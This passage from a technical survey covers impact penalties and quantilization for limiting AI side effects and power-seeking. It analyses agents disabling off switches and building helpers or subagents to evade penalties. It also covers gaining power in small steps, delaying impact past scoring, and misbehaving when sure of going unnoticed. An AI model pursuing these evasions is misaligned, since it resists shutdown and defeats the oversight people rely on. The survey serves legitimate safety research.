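where $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent needs and $n'_i$ is the number the reference agent needs. Suppose the agent has taken the sushi and could carry it to some shelf in three steps. It would score 0.97 for that goal on its own, but the reference agent let the person eat the sushi and can never get there, so the credit is zero. If the agent breaks a vase that the reference agent left whole, it loses credit for every goal that needs the vase. These are the same incentives that relative reachability gives, because the agent can't change how far the reference agent has to go.

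Under the paper's exact definition, an extra reward creates an interference incentive if an agent with no task could earn more of that reward by departing from the baseline than by following it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose there is a 10% probability that someone will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop that person, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when nobody comes. To get both right, it has to compare its actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion. This is possible in a simulation that replays the same random numbers, but not in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein instead wanted to compare probabilities averaged over such accidents, so that the agent wouldn't be penalised for chaotic changes in the weather.

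For the experiments, Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which the agent must collect coins among boxes that can get stuck. They set the penalty weight as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its task, a method that doesn't require a hidden measure of good behaviour. The table gives the average number of failures per episode. The vase here stands on the shortest path.

| Extra reward for | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
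|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked wherever it could run, but a grid with three boxes and three coins was already too big for it. The neural network could handle that puzzle, though it got about one box stuck per episode.

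Robot planning research has since taken up a similar idea. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) has a robot include the expected effort of later tasks when planning the current one. In one example, the robot has to clear a white block out of its way. A short-sighted planner leaves the block in the blue region and has to move it again when the next task needs that space. The anticipatory planner uses a little more effort at the start to move the block straight to the white region. The robot avoids side effects that would make its own later tasks harder, but these are only some of the side effects that other people would mind.

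### Control that costs nothing

Relative reachability penalises an agent for reducing its ability to reach states. If an agent collects every key in a building but can put them all back, the undiscounted version gives no penalty, because it ignores how long returning them would take. The discounted version takes that time into account. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the original arrangement falls from 1 to 0.61 if returning the keys takes 50 steps, but only to 0.95 if it takes 5. A faster and more capable agent therefore receives a smaller penalty for the same amount of control.

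The formula also counts only the states that the agent can reach. If the agent locks someone in a room and keeps the key, it can still bring about every state it could before, including the one where the person walks out. The prisoner now has far fewer options, and Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power would reflect that loss, but relative reachability would not.

The penalty can even give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The earlier choice between two doors has six states: the fork, the room behind the right door, shutdown, and three other end states. Suppose the agent would stay at the fork if it did nothing, so that all six are reachable from the baseline. Going left leaves only shutdown reachable, so the agent loses five of the six states. Going right leaves the room and three end states, so it loses two. If the penalty ignores distance, it is 0.83 for the left door and 0.33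 for the right. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner makes a similar point about penalties that compare the world with its present state. Under such a penalty, a running agent would be heavily penalised for letting anyone switch it off.

If someone else is about to switch the agent off, the "never acted" baseline already includes the shutdown. The 2018 paper tested this in a world where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With that baseline, relative reachability did not prevent the agent from disabling the switch, probably because an agent that is off can reach almost no states, so staying on loses very little reachability compared with the baseline. The paper has no result for the pausing baseline because its method of simulating the future didn't work in that world.

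Penalising gains in reachability as well as losses stopped the agent from disabling the off switch, but it also increases the penalty on useful changes. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can get around a penalty on its own gains by building a helper, because the helper's abilities don't count as the agent's. A penalty on losses alone avoids this problem but doesn't protect the off switch.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

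These problems concern one measure, but Lindner and colleagues' critique applies to the whole family. All the "do nothing" baselines assume that inaction is safe, but a car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving. On a winding road, pausing at any moment would lead to a crash, so an agent with the pausing baseline isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

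Simulating the future with an idle agent can also penalise the agent for effects it would never have. A robot that jumps over a gap plans to land on its feet, but the simulated robot does nothing after the jump, so the penalty counts a fall that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next instead.

Their example of a chemical plant shows how a penalty can fail by treating all changes of the same size alike. The AI is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because a weight high enough to prevent the poison also shuts the plant down. A plain penalty on change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do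 so for free.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask a person to decide whether this particular change is welcome.

### Whether counting states can track what people value

Counting reachable states was originally attractive because nobody had to tell the agent which states matter. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that this can't work. In its example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and if it takes the fastest route, it will kick a bucket of water into the pool. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it. If someone has balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If it is the last bathwater of somebody's dead husband, no one can restore it. The robot can't avoid every change that someone might consider irreversible, because almost any action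 is irreversible according to some possible preference.

Krakovna replied that designers can adjust the penalty in two ways. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, a lower penalty weight lets it kick the bucket. If the water is precious, designers can give more weight to states in which the water is still there. Krakovna thinks the agent might infer such weights from how people have arranged the world. Krakovna also sees no need for an impact measure to be free of human values, as long as it requires less information about them than learning them in full would, and Armstrong agreed.

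Armstrong and Krakovna disagreed more about how much a penalty can achieve just by counting reachable states. Armstrong compared a pedestrian who dies with a pigeon that flies off the road, and argued that an agent needs to know what these things are to see that only the death is terrible. Krakovna answered that killing the pedestrian removes more options, so the measure already distinguishes the two cases.

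The penalty does separate them, but its size depends on how the designers describe the world. Suppose a person could be in any of 1,000 places, a television could show any of 1,000 channels, and a vase is either whole or broken. If distance doesn't matter, killing the person and destroying the television each remove about 99.9% of the reachable states, and breaking the vase removes 50%. The penalty for killing the person is then the same as for destroying the television, and only about twice the penalty for breaking the vase. Weighting the states unequally could correct this, but somebody would have to supply the weights or the agent would have to learn them.

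*Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the butterfly effects of running a computer. An impact measure can ignore these effects only if it describes the world in much the same terms people use to judge how good the world is.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accepts that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values. Krakovna would like the agent to describe the world as coarsely as possible while still recording every difference people care about, perhaps by using concepts a neural network has already learned from doing tasks for people. It's uncertain whether this would be easier than teaching the agent human values directly. Krakovna sees a possible advantage in people being able to inspect the impact part of the reward separately. Krakovna had already asked, in slides from a talk published by the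 Future of Life Institute (2019), whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether agents could learn to avoid them from human feedback.

In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner separates two jobs that people expect of an impact measure. One is choosing between harms, such as running over ten cats or two pigeons, which requires information about what people value. The other is preventing a catastrophic grab for power, which Turner thinks will not require that information if the problem has a clean solution.

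## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Turner's own impact penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), addresses the second of these aims, preventing power-seeking. Turner proposed it in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the best score it could reach on that goal from its current state. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to its task, and lowers its reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them.

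The version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested has the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{scale}(s)}\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best expected return on auxiliary goal $i$ after action $a$. The scale is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so the penalty measures proportional change.

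Suppose the broom has three auxiliary goals: polishing the window, stacking logs and sweeping the floor.

| Action | Window | Logs | Floor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Carry a bucket | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.02λ |
| Build a second broom | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30λ |
| Break the window | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40λ |

Carrying a bucket takes a little time away from everything else, so it has a small penalty. Breaking the window ruins one goal. Building a second broom damages nothing, but it has a large penalty because a helper would be useful for all three goals.

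Gains in ability are penalised, even though some are harmless, such as a robot getting better at stacking logs, because of instrumental convergence. If resources and survival help with most goals, an agent that acquires them will raise many of its Q-values at once, even for goals picked at random. *Towards a New Impact Measure* therefore predicts that random goals will work for calculating the penalty. The designer doesn't have to define power or list the ways of getting it.

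Shutdown is the clearest case. An agent that is off can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so if someone is about to switch it off, disabling the switch raises all of its Q-values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. The two-sided penalty does, and it also discourages an agent from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to, because that would lower all of its Q-values.

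### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off switch that would otherwise stop the agent after two steps
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

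The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random score between 0 and 1. The penalty weight was 0.67. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The table also covers versions of AUP with one design choice changed.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
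| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, learned by trial and error without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

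The vase and pallet columns illustrate the same points about baselines as the previous section. AUP's added benefit appears in the off-switch column, but penalising gains was not enough to pass that test. The agent that learned by trial and error also penalised gains, and it failed because it compared each action with only one step of waiting.

A single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent is on shows why that fails. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on forever is worth 250 points. An agent that disables the switch now can get all 250, while one that waits can still get 249 because it has time to disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1 point, although the real choice is between 250 points and none. The planning agents avoided this mistake with the remedy for the falling vase, which was to simulate several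 idle steps after each option. By the end of those steps, the agent was still running if it had disabled the switch and off if it had waited.

An agent passes the off-switch test by letting itself be shut down before it reaches the goal. The designers wanted this, but the penalty doesn't depend on who installed the switch or why. Krakovna pointed out that if the "switch" were just an obstacle in the environment, the agent should disable it but would still leave it alone.

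The experiments support random goals less than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also penalised gains and compared each action with pausing, so the better results come from those two choices. Random goals did work, though, and five of them were enough in the crate world.

The scale also limits the penalty weight $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which leaves the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. Finishing the task therefore earns $1 - \lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

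### One random goal in a larger world

The grids had a few dozen states, but *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a set of puzzles with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns also grow on the grid, but they don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

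Learning 30 random goals in a world this size would have taken far too much data, so the agent had only one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to summarise each screen as a single number. This number became the auxiliary reward, and it was not designed to track green cells. The agent then spent a million steps learning to raise it and 3.9 million more learning the real task with the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during that final stage.

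The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained without a penalty. Another agent received a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward against PPO's | Simpler penalty against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
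| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

The simpler penalty did well where nothing changed unless the agent changed it, because counting changed cells there is nearly the same as counting damage. It failed when new cells kept appearing. It also penalised the agent for moving a crate that it could move back. AUP penalises such moves less. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can undo a move in one step, the move changes its attainable utility by at most 1 on any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the maximum attainable utility on such a goal is about 33.

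Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, although this reason alone implies that more goals should work better, as they had in the small grids. The paper has no firm explanation. Replacing the learned summary with a random mixture of the pixels nearly halved side effects on the task with random new cells, but helped little on the other tasks.

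The results also depend on which levels are used. In a second set of runs on the first task, agents with the same settings earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% of its side effects in the main experiment. The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on. With a much higher penalty weight, they stopped moving.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used small agents trained from scratch for a single game. In SafeLife, AUP reduced side effects, but the game had no off switch and nobody to take power from. The evidence that AUP reduces power-seeking therefore comes only from the small grid with the off switch.

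### Whether a neutral penalty can be safe and useful

*Towards a New Impact Measure* presents AUP as neutral about human values and applicable to any goal in any computable environment. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that a measure could be neutral, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Getting two of the three is easy. Suppose a task can earn at most 1 point, and the agent loses 2 points for taking any action. This penalty requires no information about human values and rules out every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, but the agent never does anything. Shah suspected that AUP might be a complicated version of this penalty.

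Turner replied that nobody had found a goal that AUP would put entirely out of reach, and that it only ruled out some ways of reaching goals. He also asked for an example of a catastrophe that a neutral measure would rate as small. Shah answered that if people had cared enormously about never losing to a machine at the board game Go, a Go program would have been a catastrophe with almost no physical effect. Turner objected that no evidence could count against this kind of criticism.

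The Go example shows that a neutral measure can't prevent everything people might fear. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim Turner cares most about, that the worst outcomes come from agents gaining power. Krakovna shares Shah's doubt and credits Shah with the point in the AXRP interview.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, had a more practical worry. He wanted AI systems to help negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems, which would change the world a great deal if they succeeded. He expected the most likely bad outcome to be gradual, with people relying on AI for more and more decisions until they could no longer control events. It is hard to see why a neutral measure would rate this loss of control as a larger impact than the help people asked for. Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact might at least slow the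 process.

### Gaining power a little at a time

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step, so each step of a long plan can look harmless. Suppose an agent could take over a building in 100 steps. Once in control, it could do well on every auxiliary goal, but it couldn't score on any of them before then.

The agent's Q-values already include the reward from a takeover, because they measure the best it could do. Each step of the plan only brings that reward one step closer than pausing would. With a discount factor of 0.996, that raises each Q-value by 0.4%. Over 100 steps the penalties add up to about $0.4\lambda$, or 0.27 points at the weight used in the small grids. A 1-point reward that arrives after 100 steps is worth 0.67 points now, which is more than the total penalty, so the agent still gains from the takeover.

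Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. If the agent takes one step of the plan and then sits idle, it is only one step ahead of an agent that was idle throughout. The planning agents passed the off-switch test because the shutdown would happen by itself, whereas a takeover needs the agent to keep acting.

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways an agent might get around the penalty. It could delay its impact until after the scoring period, or act early to dampen people's reactions to what it does later. It could also build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and holds its scores on the auxiliary goals constant. Turner's remedy is to add a prohibitive penalty for any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This might penalise building the device, which is useless for the task, but it wouldn't penalise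 the takeover, because every step of the takeover makes the agent's goal more attainable.

In the same post, Turner expects AUP agents to avoid anything that might make people more likely to switch them off. He counts this as an advantage, since it would discourage behaviour that people dislike. But he accepts that such an agent would do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

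### A helper that never shows up in the penalty

The most damaging objection is that penalties on an agent's own gains don't count a helper's power. Naiff and Goel raised it, and Armstrong worked it out for AUP in two 2020 posts, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* and *Appendix*.

*Appendix* illustrates this with a long corridor. A blue button at the far end gives a task reward of 1 when any robot stands on it. Glowing squares are set into the wall at regular intervals, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. Gaining this ability represents becoming very powerful. The single auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The agent's attainable utility for the red button therefore measures how close it is to power.

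In this example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts two moves from a glowing square. It could reach the red button in three turns, so its attainable utility is $0.9^3 = 0.73$. This rises to 0.81 when the agent is one move from the glowing square and 0.9 when it is on the square. The penalty weight is 10, with no scaling to keep the arithmetic simple. The corridor takes 30 turns to walk, and the agent could build a helper from nearby parts in five turns.

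| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, always staying two moves from a glowing square | 30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Step on a glowing square and teleport | 3 | 0.73 | 1.46 | −0.73 |
| Build a helper, then do nothing | 8 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

Without the third plan, the penalty works as intended. The agent zigzags down the corridor and never approaches a source of power.

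The agent can avoid the penalty completely by building a helper. While it builds, it stays two moves from a glowing square, and walking there is still its own quickest way to the red button, so its attainable utility stays at 0.73 throughout. After switching the helper on, the agent does nothing forever. AUP compares the agent's actions with doing nothing, so from then on the penalty is exactly zero. The helper walks to the glowing square, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. Raising the penalty weight makes no difference, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

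The details differ with other baselines. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, for example, the helper has to keep the agent's attainable utility at its original level. The helper can do this by hindering the agent, or by promising to press the red button after a suitable delay if the agent ever asks, which the agent never does.

An obvious fix is to count the helper's power as well, but the agent would then need a way to recognise helpers. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out that a helper could be as simple as a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the button, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried.

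Armstrong's more general point doesn't require a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by limiting its own future choices. For example, an agent that prevents itself from turning while it walks can go straight past a forbidden square, because it could no longer step onto that square. The penalty was supposed to stop the agent from being able to do certain things, but in practice it may only stop the agent from doing the particular things listed as auxiliary goals.

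### Turner's answer and later work

Turner replied under *Appendix* that this was the main open problem in measuring impact, but thought a better design could fix it. In late February 2020, Turner proposed a revision that uses the agent's own goal as the only auxiliary goal. A helper that pursues the agent's goal would then add to the penalty, because it makes that goal easier to achieve. The revision also divides each gain by what the agent would lose by waiting one step. In the building example, each step of the takeover would then have a penalty of about $\lambda$, for a total of about $100\lambda$.

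Someone writing as Ofer first pointed out a way around this too, and Armstrong described it in detail. The agent can program the helper to waste a turn if completed on schedule, and to start at once if completed a turn late. Pausing the construction then loses nothing, so continuing it never counts as a gain. Turner listed this among the remaining problems.

Krakovna rejected the revision for other reasons. She imagined an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at this, so it would be penalised for reading them. Accidentally releasing a virus that killed most people would not make it better at designing viruses, so it would not be penalised for that. Shah questioned whether the idea was coherent, because pursuing a goal over time usually means putting oneself in a better position to achieve it. Penalising that might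 leave only two kinds of agent, one that does nothing and one that pursues its goal as if there were no penalty.

In the 2022 dissertation, Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and asks whether designers could still build agents that have limited impact and don't seek power. Turner's evidence for AUP is that it produced cautious behaviour that preserved options in small grids and in worlds based on the Game of Life. Turner has since come to doubt that a reward function specifies an agent's goal.

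### AUP as one of five ranked terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the impact penalty a smaller role. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate utilities, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority utility can't outweigh a higher-priority one.

The setting is a one-round game in which neither the agent nor the person sees the whole state of the world. The agent can act immediately and disable its off switch, propose an action and wait for the person's answer, or shut itself down. The weights below are made up, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the task utility lies between −1 and 1.

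| Utility | What it rewards | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the person's answer (+1, otherwise −1) | 34 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Saying only true things (+1, otherwise −1) | 22 |
| Low impact | Leaving the auxiliary scores unchanged | 21 |
| Task | Doing the job | 1 |

The low-impact term adapts AUP to an agent that can't see everything:

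$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\Big|$$

Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the world before the action, $b'$ is its belief afterwards, and $u_i$ gives each state a score between 0 and 1. This score describes the state as it is, whereas the Q-values in Turner's penalty measure the best the agent could do in future. The term therefore detects a gain in power only if the designer chooses scores that depend on power, such as a score for whether the off switch works.

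Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this game waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. Within those limits it does the task as well as it can.

The deference term is almost entirely responsible for keeping the agent under control. With the example weights, an agent that acts without permission loses 68 points on deference and can gain at most 67 from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined. Removing the low-impact term would give the agent even less reason to act without permission. The agent defers because the designer rewards deferring directly, so the theorem doesn't show that penalising changes in attainable utility makes an agent accept shutdown.

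The impact term affects the choice only between options that do equally well on the three terms above it, such as two proposals the agent could put to the person. Even then, the guarantee requires a minimum penalty for irreversible actions, which is 0.1 in the example. An action with a penalty of 0.05 would lose about 1 point on impact but could gain up to 2 on the task. The proofs also don't require any particular auxiliary goals, so they provide no evidence that a given set would detect the harms people care about.

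A corrigible agent can still do harm if the person approves a bad plan. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average, and that the person always says no when the available evidence favours stopping. The second assumption is hard to meet if the agent's plans are too complicated for the person to judge.

Nayebi also allows for mistakes in learning the utilities and in planning. The chance of failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the example weights, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.01 points allows a failure rate of up to 11%. Wider gaps between the weights reduce the constant, but larger weights magnify any error in the utilities they multiply.

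The guarantee is much weaker when the game has many rounds, because each safety margin then has to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. One of these margins is at most $\alpha_4$, the weight on low impact. The bound on later gains is more than $8\alpha_4\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the three higher weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, however large the weights are. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of its full value, so it would hardly plan ahead. The agents in SafeLife, by comparison, had a discount factor of 0.97.

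Two further results for many rounds are also weak. Nayebi tracks people's loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1 and bounds the chance that it ever passes a given level. Over 100 rounds, the chance of passing 0.9 is guaranteed only to be at most 99.6%. The second result guarantees that people benefit, but only if the task utility of safe behaviour is at least the maximum possible in every round. Taken literally, this condition can hold only when safe behaviour always achieves that maximum, and even then the formula allows no error.

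Nayebi addresses Armstrong's helpers by assuming that the agent has a special action for creating new agents, and that every agent created this way inherits the same five utilities. This would cover a copy of the agent, but not a boulder or a program that the agent writes by ordinary means. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules, although an efficient randomised test can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

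## Staying close to trusted behaviour

Attainable utility preservation tracks what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent can get around it by building a helper. A designer could instead limit how far the agent's choices depart from those of someone they trust. This limit discourages the agent from building an unrestrained helper, because a trusted person would hardly ever build one.

In Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, the designer supplies a trusted distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each available action. The agent ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With $q = 0.01$, the enchanted broom might choose as follows.

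| Action | Trusted broom | Expected score | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Carry one bucket | 49% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Carry two buckets | 0.9999% | 0.95 | 99.99% |
| Seize the town's water supply | 0.0001% | 0.9995 | 0.01% |

A maximiser would seize the water supply every time. The trusted broom does it once in a million choices and the quantilizer once in ten thousand.

The quantilizer can't do worse than that at this value of $q$. It keeps 1% of the trusted probability and scales it up to 100%, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the trusted probability of an action and $\pi_q(a)$ is the quantilizer's, then $\pi_q(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that each action does, which is never negative. Then

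$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

Expected harm rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. The designer doesn't need to know $c$ or choose a deviation measure, which is a big advantage over impact penalties.

The same cap applies to successes. If trusted chemists would find a cure for cancer once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ finds it at most once in ten thousand. The bound also gives little protection if the trusted distribution is already fairly dangerous. If people cause a disaster once in a hundred choices, the same quantilizer might cause one every time.

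Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers written objectives that leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose 90% of the trusted people's actions each have an unrecorded benefit of 1 point and the other 10% each do 9 points of unrecorded harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful tenth also scores best on the written objective, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does 9 points of unrecorded harm every time. Carey proves that if the unrecorded benefits and harms have no limit, only plain imitation of the trusted people has any guarantee.

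Carey also tried quantilizers in three games with badly chosen rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on recorded human play beat the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did much better in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$, but somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

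### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster takes three steps and the trusted broom takes each of them 1% of the time, so it causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses afresh from the best 1% of actions at each step will cause the disaster with certainty if each of the three steps falls in that 1%.

The agent could instead rank whole plans and choose once, which restores the limit of one in ten thousand. But a factor of 100 gives only 6.6 bits of selection however long the plan is, so over a long task the agent can hardly improve on the people it imitates. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the method to choose a policy for a whole sequence of decisions, with an unknown penalty in place of Taylor's general unknown cost.

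An agent that accepts any plan above a certain score might build a maximiser to help it, because that is an effective way to pass the threshold. MIRI points out that a quantilizer avoids this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. I would be less confident if that distribution were based on programmers' behaviour, because building optimisers is part of their job.

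### The penalty in language-model training

Developers of language models use a softer limit. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_0$:

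$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(a)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $a$ is a complete answer and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. In practice, the reward is usually given at the end of the answer, while the penalty accumulates token by token. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so relative entropy is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

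where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $R(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is fixed. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula for majority voting in He and colleagues' analysis is the case where the most common answer earns 1 and all others earn 0.

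Suppose the reference model seizes the water supply once in a million choices, and doing so earns 1 point more than anything else it does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the trained agent seizes the supply 2% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%, whereas halving $q$ only doubles the quantilizer's cap. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that when the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the reward alone determines which one the trained model favours.

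The penalty does imply a cap if the reward is bounded. When every reward is between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, so a $\beta$ of about 0.22 gives roughly the same protection as $q = 0.01$.

An entropy bonus on actions is a special case of this penalty. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among $n$ actions, then $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln n - H(\pi)$, and the objective becomes

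$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(a)] + \beta H(\pi) - \beta \ln n$$

The last term is constant, so rewarding entropy is the same as keeping the agent close to one that acts at random. This is safe only where random behaviour is safe. It might not be safe in a reactor control room, because the bonus does not distinguish a button that causes a meltdown from the others.

The bonus also does little about power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers a choice among three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, with two in one group and the third on its own. The values can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. In four of these, an agent with the policy above, a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$ chooses from the larger group at least 99% of the time. A maximiser would do so in the same four.

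### Rewards with extreme errors

The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

How bad this gets depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small relative entropy from the reference. If the extreme rewards come from errors, these policies' answers may be no better than the reference model's.

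Their proof uses a policy that produces rewards above a threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model, which raises its average reward by about $c$ or more. I calculated the policy's divergence from the reference model for $c = 10$, with a heavy tail of $1/t^3$ and a light one of $e^{-t}$. The last column uses a different measure, described below.

| Threshold $t$ | Relative entropy, heavy tail (nats) | Relative entropy, light tail (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail (nats) |
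|---|---|---|---|
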